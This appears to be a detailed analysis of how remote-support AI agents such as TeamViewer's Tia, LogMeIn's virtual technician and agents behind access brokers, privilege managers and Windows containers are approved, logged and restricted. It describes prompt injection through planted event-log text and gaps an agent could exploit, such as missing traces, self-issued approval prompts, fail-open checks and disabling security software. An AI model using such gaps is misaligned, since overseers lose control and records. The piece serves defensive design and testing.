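| Takes actions my IT team has pre-approved | 7% |
| Acts once I have reviewed and approved the action | 28% |
| Gives recommendations but takes no action | 43% |
| None: I make all decisions myself | 18% |

The 28% chose a model in which they review the action themselves, but when Tia repairs an employee's laptop, somebody else reviews it. The survey therefore provides little evidence that employees favor Tia's arrangement. Only 7% chose the option that mentions the IT team's approval, and that option concerns actions approved in advance. Technicians would be in a different position, but the respondents were managers and employees in general.

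In the full report, the 61% preferred that AI take no independent action at all. The headline of TeamViewer's press release about the survey, *75% of employees use AI daily, but 61% want human oversight* (2026), also blurs this result, and the release describes the 61% as people who want human oversight before AI acts. Another 28% wanted to approve each action themselves, so 89% wanted either no independent action or the final say.

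In the same survey, 47% said they were very or completely comfortable with AI resolving, without human input, IT issues that would normally need a ticket, yet only 11% had chosen either of the options in which AI acts without their own approval each time. People seem to answer quite differently when the question names a familiar task. The survey also found that 72% don't check every AI output before using it, which is a poor sign for a safeguard that depends on somebody reading each proposal.

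The survey report also contains a small error. It lists ten countries, with samples totaling 4,600 people. The press release leaves out Canada, and the other nine samples add up to the stated total of 4,200, so the Canadian entry is probably a mistake. This hardly changes the results, but vendors' surveys rarely get the checking that academic work does.

### What Tia's traces record

TeamViewer calls its audit records for Tia "Tia AI Traces". They contain the actions Tia performed, the results it returned and the approvals it received. Administrators can read them in connection reports and on the Session Insights pages. The traces are much better than a log showing only that a technician had full control at a certain time. If a VPN profile disappeared, an investigator could see whether Tia deleted it, what the result was and whether someone approved the deletion. TeamViewer doesn't publish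 a field-by-field format, so it's hard to tell how the traces compare with the fuller records discussed later, which identify the agent separately from the person it acts for.

The launch release says that TeamViewer records every action Tia takes, but the guide for technicians says that traces currently require Session Insights to be enabled. A company that turns that feature off to protect employees' privacy would also lose the detailed record of what Tia did.

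This could easily happen on the machines that matter most. Administrators can exclude devices from Session Insights, and executives' laptops are an obvious choice. If the administrator forgets to block Tia on the same laptops, a technician might be able to run repairs there without leaving a trace. TeamViewer doesn't say that Resolve is disabled when traces are unavailable. A sensible company would make it a rule to allow Resolve only where Session Insights is on.

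The meaning of "enabled" is also unclear here. TeamViewer's April defaults turn the feature on, but the technician has to start each summary of an outgoing support session. If traces need only the feature to be on, most customers will have them. If they need a running summary, then by default the technician decides whether Tia's actions are recorded. TeamViewer also doesn't say whether the trace is kept if someone discards the summary.

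It is also unclear whether customers can delete traces. TeamViewer keeps customers' data until the contract ends unless they delete it earlier, and says they can delete stored AI material "such as Session Insights and scripts" in bulk at any time. It doesn't list traces among the things they can delete, but it stores them with the customer's other data and integrates them with Session Insights. Anyone who can open a session summary can also edit or delete it, according to TeamViewer's guide to Session Insights. It is safest to assume that an administrator, or an intruder using an administrator's account, could erase the evidence. Official advice on protecting logs, covered later, addresses this risk. Until TeamViewer clarifies whether traces can be deleted, a company that needs reliable records should regularly copy them to a system that its TeamViewer administrators can't alter.

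A session recording would provide some backup evidence. One TeamViewer policy automatically records every incoming session on a device, and another prevents the technician from pausing or stopping the recording. By default the file goes to a Downloads folder, where it is easy to delete, though administrators can choose another location. But a script running in the background may change nothing on the screen, so the video could show an idle desktop while Tia deleted the profile.

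### How LogMeIn's agents ask for approval

GoTo, which makes the competing LogMeIn Resolve, has taken a similar approach. On 19 May it announced a Resolution Agent that interprets a request for help, asks follow-up questions, runs diagnostics on the device and carries out fixes with "one-click technician approval" (GoTo, 2026). *GoTo adds new AI tools to LogMeIn Resolve & Rescue platforms* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade press report, repeated this description on 2 June. As with Tia, the technician gives approval, not the device user. GoTo's announcement omits the most important details, including what the technician sees before clicking and whether one click covers a single command or a whole repair.

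An older AI feature in the same product, the "virtual technician", shows why this matters. GoTo began its open beta in March 2025. The human technician approves a plain-language plan with a goal and a list of steps. The model then looks at the endpoint's screen, chooses an action and operates the mouse or keyboard, repeating this cycle until it judges the plan complete or gives up. LogMeIn's support guide says the model may depart from the listed steps if one seems impossible or unnecessary, or if it finds a better way to reach the goal.

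This flexibility helps when an installation wizard has an unexpected button, but it also makes the approval much less exact. A technician might approve the plan "restart the VPN service and check the connection", with the goal of restoring VPN access. If the restart fails, the virtual technician could try to reach that goal by reinstalling the client instead. Windows' permission prompts wouldn't necessarily stop it, because it can confirm them, although it can't enter separate credentials. Tia's approval rule for system-changing scripts is stricter, at least as written, because the technician approves the change itself.

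With LogMeIn, either the technician or the device user can cancel a running plan at any time. TeamViewer's instructions for Tia don't mention such an option for the device user. But the device user may not be there to cancel a plan. *Built for your workflows*, a guide by Laurel, a member of GoTo's staff, explains that the virtual technician works only in unattended sessions for now. The guide also suggests using the virtual technician to move hundreds of devices from Windows 10 to Windows 11 in parallel, which leaves one technician with far more activity than anyone could watch.

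Much like Tia's, the virtual technician's records depend on another feature. It can report a simple result, such as a ping time, when it finishes, but the beta guide says this doesn't go into the session report or the ticket. LogMeIn's AI session notes include a timestamped list of events, but only if the company has turned on session recording. GoTo enabled the virtual technician for every technician by default during the beta, so a company could have had the agent without the notes.

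### Claims without an outside test

No independent test of Tia seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and TeamViewer's launch release cites none. TeamViewer says its AI has protections against prompt injection, rate limits, and monitoring for abuse, but it doesn't explain how the protections work or publish how often attacks get past them. When it wrote its security FAQ, the company was still seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The certification audit would mainly assess how TeamViewer manages its AI, and wouldn't measure how often Tia follows instructions planted in a Windows event log.

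A customer could find out some of this with the 100-device test group. An administrator could plant a harmless instruction to create an empty file with a particular name in the event logs of a few test laptops, then have technicians ask Tia to diagnose a VPN fault. If Tia proposed a script that creates the file, that would show the planted instruction had influenced it. Comparing each laptop's files and settings before and after every supposedly read-only script would catch unwanted changes, including those the technicians missed. Running some sessions without starting a summary would show whether traces appear anyway.

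## Temporary access through a broker: BeyondTrust, Ping and HashiCorp

A company can choose which technicians may use Tia's Resolve mode, but their permission lasts until an administrator removes it. Just-in-time access, which companies usually provide through an access broker, would limit that permission to one repair. BeyondTrust, Ping Identity and HashiCorp already sold this kind of control over human administrators and now market it for AI agents. Their products differ greatly in what they let an agent do today.

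### From request to revocation

A just-in-time grant starts when the agent asks the broker for access. The request specifies the endpoint, the action, the time needed and, ideally, a helpdesk ticket. The broker checks the request against the company's policy. It might check that the ticket is open, that the technician is responsible for this laptop, and that the company lets agents perform this action. The broker may approve a request to read the network settings based on policy alone, but it holds a request to change something until a person approves it.

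The broker then takes a password or certificate from a vault, an encrypted store for credentials, or has the vault create a new one for this task. It logs in to the endpoint and gives the agent the open connection but not the credential. Vendors call this credential injection. Withholding the credential is especially useful with language models, because anything a model reads may turn up in its output or in a log, and an attacker could plant text instructing it to repeat a password.

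Access ends at a time set in advance (expiry) or is withdrawn earlier, normally because the task is done (revocation). In both cases the broker must invalidate the credential, delete any temporary account and close the connection.

With a 15-minute grant, the restart in the VPN repair might go like this.

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Request | The agent, which has already read the network settings, asks to restart the VPN service |
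| 10:00 | Policy check | The broker confirms that the ticket is open and names this laptop |
| 10:02 | Approval | The technician reads the request and approves the restart |
| 10:02 | Credential | The broker logs in with a temporary account that can restart this one service |
| 10:03 | Session | The agent restarts the service and tests the connection |
| 10:05 | Revocation | The VPN works, so the broker closes the session and deletes the account |
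| 10:17 | Expiry | Access would have ended now if nobody had ended it earlier |

If the restart doesn't help, the agent must make a new request before it can delete the profile, which gives the technician a chance to save a copy. The laptop must also reach the broker over the ordinary internet, because its VPN has failed.

The temporary account's rights matter more here than its time limit. If the broker logs the agent in as a full administrator, the agent can perform all five actions for 15 minutes, and PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds. The time limit mainly protects against later misuse, for example by someone who finds the credential in a log the following week.

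The employee at the laptop has no part in this sequence, even if their "Allow" opened the screen-sharing session.

### HashiCorp's demonstration

HashiCorp, which IBM owns, makes an access broker called Boundary and a credential store called Vault. Its *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* follows an agent as it diagnoses and repairs a broken web server. The agent runs on an operator's workstation and identifies itself to Boundary with a short-lived credential from Vault. After a monitoring alert, it connects to the server under a temporary account, reads the service's status, recent log entries and settings file, and finds that the port is set to "not-a-number". It uses a second temporary account to look up the affected customers in a database. It then proposes to correct the file and restart the service, lists the exact commands, and waits for the operator to type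 "yes" before making the repair under a third account.

Each account name contains the operator's name, a label for the agent and a time. If that time is when the account was created, the repair started almost 20 minutes after the diagnosis started. A single 15-minute grant covering both would have expired before the repair began. Separate grants let the operator think for as long as necessary without leaving the agent connected.

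In the demonstration, the agent used sudo to read the log and the settings file. Sudo is the Linux command that runs another command with higher rights, normally those of root. HashiCorp doesn't show any limit on which commands the diagnostic account could run with sudo. Without one, the agent could have changed the file before anyone gave approval by typing "yes".

Boundary wouldn't necessarily have prevented that, because it checks permission when a connection opens. A broker that works this way limits which machines the agent can reach, but relies on the account on each machine to limit the commands. HashiCorp presents this approach as an advantage over gateways that inspect every tool call, and it may be right that those gateways can add complexity as agents become more active.

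The request for a "yes" also seems to come from the agent's own program. HashiCorp doesn't describe Boundary checking the answer independently, so a faulty or manipulated program might be able to open the repair session without asking. It would be safer for the broker to ask the operator directly, through a channel the agent can't write to, such as an app on the operator's phone.

Companies can already use Boundary to give agents temporary accounts, inject credentials and record sessions, and administrators can terminate a live session. Replay currently covers only interactive SSH connections, with other protocols to follow. A repair of a Windows laptop over Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) would therefore leave no recording to play back. HashiCorp is still inviting customers to join an early access programme for new Boundary features aimed at agents.

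Vault's features for agents are at a similar stage. HashiCorp announced a registry of agents, policies written for them, and per-request permissions that expire after a task or a set time. At the time, selected customers were trying these features, and a public beta was planned for a later release. So for now, HashiCorp's products treat an agent much like any other user with a short-lived account.

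### What agents can do through BeyondTrust

BeyondTrust makes Privileged Remote Access, a broker for administrators and other privileged users, and Remote Support, which serves helpdesks. Privileged Remote Access already has several of the controls in the sequence. It can end a session when a time limit runs out, a policy requires it or an administrator intervenes. The *Privileged Remote Access 26.1.1 release notes* describe a new interface that lets other programs track the remaining time and warn the user.

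A company can also require a reason before anyone connects. The reason must be at least eight characters long, according to BeyondTrust's *Privileged Remote Access 26.2.1 release notes*, so "VPN down" would barely pass. If the company requires both a reason and a ticket number, the product asks for only one of them. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so for agents, a ticket number that someone can check is much more useful than a written reason.

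BeyondTrust's credential injection, which enters a stored password automatically, now works with VNC, a screen-sharing protocol found on some old industrial machines. VNC has no secure way to receive the password, so the password crosses the network in clear text. Administrators have to turn this on for each machine and accept a notice about it.

All of this is for human users. AI agents connect separately through the Pathfinder MCP gateway, which BeyondTrust's *Pathfinder 26.1* describes as an early access feature for customers in the US region who opt in. An agent connects to one address to reach tools for seven categories of BeyondTrust products. The tools only retrieve information. Each request runs under the identity of the person who created the agent's access token, and the agent sees only what that person is allowed to see.

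For Privileged Remote Access, that includes active sessions, credential checkouts and past approvals, according to BeyondTrust's *MCP Gateway and AI Query Assistant*. Each answer includes the relevant user, session or endpoint identifiers and the query time, so an administrator can check it against the underlying data. In the VPN repair, an agent could find out who last connected to the laptop and who approved the connection, which would help if the technician suspected that a colleague had deleted the profile. The agent couldn't open a session to the laptop or restart the service.

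BeyondTrust advertised more than this in a press release some time after August 2025. In the release, reproduced in CIO Influence's *BeyondTrust Delivers Identity Security Controls for AI, Turning Agent Visibility into Action*, the company says its MCP server allows just-in-time requests and credential rotations, and calls the new controls "production-ready". According to the technical documentation for version 26.1, the gateway cannot be used to change anything in BeyondTrust's products. *BeyondTrust adds AI identity controls to Pathfinder* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the MCP server was still in early access on 5 August 2026.

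BeyondTrust's *Pathfinder MCP gateway*, a documentation page for its credential store Password Safe, leaves it unclear whether the gateway allows write access. It lists a "Full" permission with read and write access, but the setting that turns the gateway on for a whole site has "Read Only" as its only active option. BeyondTrust may have added the broader permission in preparation for a later version. The press release is not good evidence that an agent can rotate a password today. Until the company explains the "Full" permission, administrators would do well to give users only the read permission.

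Agents also need a token for the gateway itself. It lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, or up to a year if the user chooses a date, which is far longer than a 15-minute grant, although users can revoke it immediately. BeyondTrust's *Welcome to Pathfinder MCP gateway* warns that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores the token as plain text in a file on the user's computer, and recommends short lifetimes and restricted access to the file. Anyone who copies the file can query the gateway as that user until the token expires or the user revokes it.

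BeyondTrust says the gateway's design reduces the potential impact of prompt injection. It does protect against changes, since planted text can't make a read-only tool delete anything. But an agent that also has an email tool could send out a list of managed systems, accounts and permissions, which would be very useful to an intruder. Running each query under the user's existing permissions doesn't help much when the user is a senior administrator who can see nearly everything.

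BeyondTrust also sells a module that checks agents' actions on the device. The module has become generally available for Windows and macOS, according to *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security with new research* (Lagonsin, 2026).

### How Ping ties an agent to a person and a laptop

Ping's Agent Privilege is for AI agents that run on an employee's computer, such as Claude Code or Cursor. Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege?* (2026) describes a gateway between these agents and the employer's MCP servers. The gateway supplies the credential, limits how long access lasts and applies policy to individual tools. The agent has no credential of its own and acts on behalf of the employee, but Ping's records distinguish the employee's actions from the agent's.

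When an agent requests a protected resource, Ping links the session to the employee and device it came from, according to Biometric Update's *Ping extends privileged access controls to Claude AI agents*. For coding agents, a certificate on the device now verifies which machine a request comes from, according to the 31 October entry in Ping Identity's *PingOne Privilege Release Notes* (2026). The same entry adds that the gateway can exchange the agent's token for one that names the employee, so the destination service receives the employee's identity rather than the gateway's.

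An investigator can then trace a change to a person and a laptop, even if the request passed through several services, but can't tell from this who wanted the change. If an agent obeys text planted in an event log, it is still running on the right laptop for the right employee, so its request looks genuine. Ping also doesn't say whether the exchanged token names the agent as well as the employee. If it names only the employee, the service's own log could attribute everything to them.

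Ping's October notes describe two kinds of approval. A transaction grant covers one exact call, while a capability grant covers any call to the target until it expires. With a transaction grant, the technician in the VPN repair would approve a single restart. A 15-minute capability grant could also let the agent delete the profile, if the same target offered that tool and no other policy stopped it. The notes for 31 October describe approvals as valid for exactly one call, without explaining what happens to capability grants.

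Companies can also write rules about the arguments in a call, such as one that lets the restart tool accept only the VPN's service name. These rules are narrower than Boundary's control, which allows or refuses a whole connection, but they work only for tools behind an MCP server. Apart from these tools, Agent Privilege covers Git repositories. Ping handles direct SSH and RDP connections to servers in its product for human administrators. A helpdesk would therefore first have to put its repair tools behind an MCP server.

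Ping's gateway can't control a request that never reaches it. In Ping Identity's *Configuring Agent Privilege*, the customer deploys the gateway, connects each application to it and registers each agent. But a coding agent usually has a command line as well. If the technician's laptop holds an SSH key for a server, the agent may be able to use the key to connect directly, and the gateway could not refuse or record that connection. Biometric Update also notes that the protection depends partly on keeping sensitive resources within the controlled route.

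A company can close much of this gap by setting its servers to accept administrative connections only from the broker. Ping also offers a way to close it on the laptop, where its device software has been able since September to block programs and network requests that break a policy. Administrators turn on discovery and enforcement separately, and with enforcement off the software only reports matches.

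For coding agents, customers also choose whether the software refuses an action or allows it ("fails open") when Ping's check is unavailable. Failing open prevents a network fault from stopping every developer, but it also lets anyone who can interrupt the check bypass it. Refusing seems better wherever an agent can change a production server.

Ping says its access controls for employees' own agents are available and that several large enterprises have begun pilots, so the controls still have only a short track record.

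### When the credential expires but the session doesn't

An endpoint normally checks a password or certificate only once, at login. After that, the connection relies on encryption keys that the two sides agreed on at the start. If an agent connects at 10:03 and its credential expires at 10:17, it can't log in again, but it could still be working in the original session at 10:40.

According to BeyondTrust's release notes, Password Safe could change an account's password while a session using that account was still open, if the session outlasted the period for which the credential had been released. BeyondTrust treated this as a fault and added a setting that controls whether the password changes when the session ends. This is reasonable for a technician in the middle of a long repair. For an agent, a company would also want the session to end when the credential's release period expires.

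A broker that carries the traffic can end access by cutting the connection. HashiCorp says Boundary grants access only for the duration of a session. This is reassuring only if the session has a sensible time limit, so customers should check both the credential's lifetime and the session's maximum length.

Cutting the connection doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent started. An agent with administrator rights could have created another account or scheduled a script to run later, and deleting its temporary account would leave either in place. Narrow rights on the endpoint prevent this, whereas a shorter time limit only gives the agent less time to do it.

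In a survey that Delinea published in October 2026, 42% of IT and security leaders said that nothing in their organization automatically withdrew an AI tool's access at the end of a session. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organizations revoke permissions on a schedule, leave credentials active until an audit, or rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Some can revoke a credential immediately but need longer to end the session.

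Delinea sells software for controlling privileged access, so it has an interest in a high figure. Help Net Security doesn't give the survey's sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 42% is. Delinea cited a sample of over 2,000 IT decision-makers for an earlier report on AI, but that was a different survey.

In the same survey, fewer than one in five organizations noticed their most recent case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening, and respondents often said detection took a day or longer. A 15-minute grant would have expired by then, so a company can't rely on someone noticing a problem and revoking access. Among employees, 76% said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. People will probably also bypass a gateway they find slow, unless the systems behind it reject connections made any other way.

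### One service with access to everything

A broker's main weakness is that it concentrates authority. It decides who may connect, obtains the credentials and opens the sessions, often for every server and laptop in the company. An intruder who takes control of it may not need to steal those credentials separately. Short expiry times don't help much, because the intruder can have the broker issue a new grant.

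One such breach, in December 2024, involved BeyondTrust's Remote Support product. The US Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate that BeyondTrust had notified it on 8 December that an attacker had stolen a key that secured a cloud service for remote technical support. The attacker used the key to override the service's security, reach some workstations in the Treasury's Departmental Offices and access unclassified documents on them. The Treasury attributed the attack to a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. By 30 December the service was offline, and the Treasury said it had no evidence that the attacker still had access.

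No AI agent was involved, and the Treasury didn't say how many workstations the attacker reached. But the letter shows why consent and approval can fail together. Both depend on the remote-access service to enforce them, and the attacker had a key that overrode the service's security.

BeyondTrust said in a statement that it had taken measures in early December and notified the limited number of customers involved (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Johns Creek company at center of U.S. Treasury hacking probe*). At the time, TechTarget reported that it was unclear how the attackers had obtained the key. Help Net Security later linked the breach to a previously unknown flaw in Remote Support.

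That article was about another serious flaw, this time in both Remote Support and older versions of Privileged Remote Access. BeyondTrust (2026) disclosed on 6 February that the flaw let an attacker run operating-system commands on an affected system without logging in. Rapid7, a security company, gave its severity as 9.9 out of 10. A security researcher had found this flaw and reported it privately, whereas BeyondTrust learned of the 2024 flaw only after attackers had used it.

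BeyondTrust patched the product for its cloud customers on 2 February, four days before the announcement. Customers who ran it on their own equipment had to install the update themselves. A listing in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, records with 75% confidence that attackers successfully exploited the flaw. The listing comes from the EU's cybersecurity agency and is based on information from Finland's national cyber security centre.

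In March, BeyondTrust also built the fix into an older line of the software, according to its *Privileged Remote Access 22.2.7 release notes* (2026). From version 26.2.1, customers with their own equipment can no longer opt out of critical security updates that install without downtime. They can still refuse an update that interrupts service, but must accept responsibility for the risk. The same version also stopped a packaged edition of one connection component from running as root, a privilege it did not need.

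In July BeyondTrust patched four more flaws in the same two products, including two critical ones that let an attacker bypass authentication (Underhill, 2026, *BeyondTrust Patches Authentication Bypass Vulnerabilities*). The California Cybersecurity Integration Center issued its own warning the next day, *Multiple Vulnerabilities Impacting BeyondTrusts Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access* (2026).

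This record is not a good reason to go back to storing passwords on technicians' laptops, where they are easy to steal, hard to track and readable by an AI agent on the same laptop. With a broker, a company at least has one system to patch and watch. It can also limit the damage from a breach by using separate brokers for office laptops and production servers.

An organization that uses a broker also needs a plan for when the broker goes offline, as the Treasury's support service did. Technicians will need another way into the machines, usually an emergency administrator account. Because that account has standing privileges, its password should be stored where no agent can reach it, and any use of the account should set off an alarm.

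## Control on the device itself: Keeper, BeyondTrust and Windows

An access broker controls how an agent reaches a laptop or server. Many brokers can't control what the agent does once it has a command shell, so some vendors put controls on the device itself. Software called an endpoint privilege manager allows, blocks or raises the privileges of individual programs and commands. Companies have used these products for years to take administrator rights away from employees without making them call the helpdesk for every installation. In 2026 BeyondTrust and Keeper Security, which sells password and access-management software, extended theirs to AI agents, and Microsoft built related limits into Windows.

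### How the software decides on one action

An endpoint privilege manager acts when a program starts, opens a protected file or asks for administrator rights. It checks the account, the program's publisher and the parent process, which is the program that launched it. The parent matters because agents mostly use ordinary tools. PowerShell is the same program whether an employee or an agent opens it, but when an agent does, the agent is the parent process.

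The software then looks for a matching policy. Keeper Security has separate policies for administrator rights, files and command lines. They can allow an action, deny it, or require a second sign-in factor, a written reason or someone's approval. Suppose an agent on the employee's laptop starts PowerShell to delete the stored VPN profile. The software traces PowerShell to the agent, finds a policy requiring approval, and holds the command until someone approves or denies it. A denied command doesn't run, regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

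Keeper Security says that when two policies conflict, the more specific one applies, and if they are equally specific, the stricter one applies. A company might deny PowerShell to all agents, then allow it on the helpdesk's laptops for a pilot. The pilot rule would override the ban because it is more specific, so a general ban does not limit what narrower rules can allow.

Tracing parent processes also has technical limits. When an agent restarts a service, the Windows service manager starts the new process, so its parent is Windows and not the agent. The same happens with a scheduled task. The privilege manager therefore has to catch the request, for instance by matching the command that makes it. If that command only names a script file, the command line doesn't show what the script does.

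### Keeper's catalogue and score

Keeper Security (2026) announced its controls for agents on 7 July, and customers can now have them enabled. The software recognizes well-known agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot from a digitally signed catalogue. Keeper Security's *Agentic AI Policy* says the software matches them on the program's name and location, its publisher or certificate, a fingerprint of the file, and its network behaviour. Any other program gets a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it behaves like an AI agent.

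This score measures whether a program is an agent, not whether its next action is dangerous. Administrators set a threshold for each policy, and Keeper's examples use 90. At that threshold, the rules for agents wouldn't apply to a home-made agent that scores 85, though Keeper's ordinary policies could still stop it. A lower threshold would catch more agents but might also hold up a harmless backup script. Keeper doesn't publish how often the score is wrong, so customers have to measure this on their own machines.

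The controls come as three policy types.

| Policy | What it controls | Use in the VPN repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI | Whether an agent may run at all | Allow only the agent the helpdesk has chosen |
| Agentic Access | The files, programs and commands a running agent may use | Require approval before the agent opens PowerShell |
| Agentic Privilege Elevation | An agent's requests for administrator rights | Require approval before it restarts the service |

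The middle policy may be too coarse for this repair. According to Keeper Security's *Agentic AI Access Policy*, administrators can select users, machines, applications and the sub-processes an agent starts. The published fields don't include a file's location or the text of a command, so it is unclear how an administrator would let an agent read the event log through PowerShell but stop it from deleting the profile through it. Keeper's older file and command-line policies can make such distinctions, and a customer may be able to combine them with the new ones.

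Keeper lets the company choose whether an assigned approver or the person using the endpoint must approve an action before it runs. With Tia, the technician decides. With Keeper, the employee could decide instead, knowing that a customer call is running over the VPN. On an unattended server, an administrator would have to decide.

The employee may also see a "Don't ask again" option that lasts a set number of hours. Keeper says this covers "the same activity" but doesn't explain how broadly it defines that. If it means any use of PowerShell by this agent, approving one restart could allow the deletion without another prompt. An earlier page, Keeper Security's *Agentic AI Governance*, stated that an approval covered only the immediate request unless the administrator offered longer periods. Limiting approval to the immediate request is safer for actions that are hard to undo.

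All three policies start in monitor mode, in which the software records matches but blocks nothing. This makes sense because a badly written rule can stop people working, but a company that never switches to enforcement only gets a log of matches. The sample policy in Keeper Security's *Agentic AI Privilege Elevation Policy* enforces approval, but its message to the employee says the policy is in monitor mode. This looks like a mistake, and an administrator who copies the sample should correct the message.

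### BeyondTrust's narrower permissions

BeyondTrust's basic approach works whether or not an agent is recognized. Its *Why "AI Coworkers" Make AI Agent Identity Governance Essential on Endpoints* points out that an agent normally runs under the account of the person who launched it and can do whatever that person can. If employees have no administrator rights, their agents have none either. Even an unknown agent that no detection score would flag still can't replace the VPN client. Companies should probably remove administrator rights first, because this also protects against ordinary malware and mistakes.

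BeyondTrust's existing privilege manager can also let one agent run and block others, and keep the programs an agent starts from gaining administrator rights. *BeyondTrust introduces tools for securing AI agents* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reported in March that the company was offering these controls for AI programs on endpoints, so Keeper's claim in July to govern such agents "for the first time" is doubtful.

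An agent without administrator rights can still open the employee's documents and use any cloud password or key the employee has stored on the laptop. BeyondTrust designed its new module, AI Agent Security, to narrow this access. As BeyondTrust (2026) described it on 30 June, the module finds the agents on a company's machines, including those that employees installed themselves, and maps what each can reach. It gives approved agents only the permissions they need, "with no default inheritance of full user credentials". It also controls which MCP servers they may connect to and, while they are running, blocks actions such as sending out credentials or erasing a database.

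BeyondTrust doesn't explain how the module does these things. An agent could erase a cloud database through an encrypted request. From the laptop, that request looks much like any other traffic to the cloud provider. The module might read the command before it runs, or inspect the agent's tool calls, and each method would miss different attacks. A customer would need to test the module on a disposable database.

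The module was in private beta in June and is now available for Windows and macOS. The June announcement also promised support for Linux and containers, so a company that wants to control agents on its Linux servers should check whether the module supports Linux yet.

### A separate Windows account for the agent

In October 2025, Microsoft announced a preview in which an agent works in its own Windows session, under its own account rather than the employee's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says the first agent to use this, Copilot Actions, runs programs under the agent account, which separates its activity from the employee's. The feature is off by default, and Windows creates the agent accounts only after an administrator turns it on. Doing so enables it for everyone who uses the machine.

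Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated in December 2025, sets out what the agent gets.

| Resource | Access in the preview |
|---|---|
| Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos | Read and write, with the employee's consent by default in newer builds |
| The rest of the employee's profile folder | Limited |
| Folders open to every signed-in user | Yes |
| Programs installed for all users | Yes, by default |
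| Connectors, which are MCP servers registered with Windows | After permission, inside the agent's workspace in newer builds |
| Administrator rights | None beyond those of the person who started the agent |

In the first builds, turning the feature on opened the six folders to agents. Newer builds let the employee choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice seems to cover all six folders together. An agent that needs one file from Downloads could then also read and change the employee's photographs.

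The last row of the table comes from Microsoft's design principles for what agents should and should not be able to do. Under another principle, rights should be specific and limited in time. The preview doesn't yet meet this principle because "Always allow" has no time limit. Microsoft also listed a fault that left agent account profiles on company machines using Microsoft's own privilege manager after the agent had finished. These profiles may be harmless, but deleting temporary accounts is an important part of making access temporary.

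Microsoft has since developed the idea into Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which it previewed in June and released for Windows 11 on 7 October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list, which the agent can't extend. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft's announcement as reposted on a Windows forum, gives the example of a coding agent that may read a production server's settings but not change them. If the agent decided that changing them was the quickest way to finish its task, Windows would block the attempt.

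Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes several kinds of container. A process container restricts a program within the employee's own session and suits short tasks such as running generated code. A session container gives the agent its own account, desktop and clipboard, much like the 2025 preview. A more strongly isolated version based on small virtual machines is still experimental. Microsoft argues for this version in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) on the grounds that language models are getting better at escaping from containers.

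Administrators can let an agent run freely at first and get a report of what the rules would have blocked, or they can block and record at the same time. Clubic notes that these reports exist only for process containers on Windows, so anyone writing rules for a session container has to work without them.

The central controls for companies are also incomplete. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported on 9 October that policies for process containers in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, would come "soon". Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) adds that Microsoft has postponed the identity controls that would separate an agent's activity from an employee's across company systems. For now, protection depends heavily on the agent's developer. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot support MXC, but the partners Microsoft named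 in June include no maker of remote-support software.

For the VPN repair, an agent in a separate account with an ordinary employee's rights could diagnose the problem but make few of the changes, because most of them need administrator rights. It also couldn't reach a VPN profile in the employee's private settings folder. The account would be a good place to run diagnostic scripts, because if one of Tia's supposedly read-only scripts tried to restart the VPN service, the restart would fail.

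Someone would have to give the agent more rights for the repair itself, either by adding them to its account or by passing the approved action to a separate program. The second way is safer because the program can accept "restart the VPN service" and nothing else.

### Gateway or device?

Keeper argues that a gateway for MCP tools misses whatever an agent does without using those tools, such as opening a local shell or writing directly to a file. Ping sells such a gateway, and its decision to add device software suggests that it agrees.

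What each control can observe depends on how the agent acts. There are at least four ways for it to delete the VPN profile.

| Method | What reaches an MCP gateway | What a privilege manager can observe |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated "delete profile" tool behind the gateway | The call, its arguments and perhaps a ticket number | The tool's program deleting a file |
| A command in a local shell | Nothing | The shell, its parent, and the command or the deletion |
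| A script sent through a general "run command" tool | The text of the script | The shell starting, but perhaps not the script's contents |
| Clicks in the VPN client's own menus | Nothing, or a series of clicks | The VPN client deleting its own profile |

Keeper's argument is right about the second row, which is the most likely case for a coding agent. But in the third row, the gateway may hold more useful information. In the last row, neither control has much information to use, because the same program creates and deletes the profile. An agent that operates the mouse, like LogMeIn's virtual technician, would look much like a person doing the same.

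A defender of gateways could reply that the operating system receives a command without the task behind it. The command to delete the profile is the same whether the technician asked for the deletion or the agent is following text planted in a log. A gateway that receives the request along with the ticket can at least compare the two.

This advantage is limited because the gateway usually gets the task description from the agent. A misled agent can attach the correct ticket number to the wrong action. The check helps mainly when the request is unrelated to the ticket, such as a firewall change during a VPN repair. It won't reveal that a restart would have fixed the problem without deleting the profile.

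Another weakness of device software is that it runs on the machine the agent is repairing, so an agent with administrator rights may be able to turn it off. BeyondTrust says an agent should never be able to change the settings of security software. An agent can't tamper with a gateway on a separate server unless it also has access to that server.

Most companies can combine control at the gateway with control on the device, and BeyondTrust sells both. In the VPN repair, the gateway or broker could check the ticket and the technician's approval, while the device allows only the approved action. It is difficult to get the approval to the device in a form it can check. Without that, the technician approves a restart at the gateway, and the privilege manager either prompts for approval again or lets the agent run any command.

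### When agent and technician share one account

Keeper's documentation describes agents that run with the rights of the user who started them. But with a remote-support agent, the language model often runs on the vendor's servers, the technician sits elsewhere, and the agent's only software on the laptop is the endpoint client. In a product like Automox's, that client runs commands as SYSTEM.

If a vendor lets an agent use the same channel as the technician, Windows receives the same command from either one. If the command deletes the VPN profile, for example, its parent process is the endpoint client and its account is SYSTEM in both cases. BeyondTrust describes the same problem for agents on an employee's laptop, where the operating system doesn't distinguish a person's commands from those of an AI tool under the same identity.

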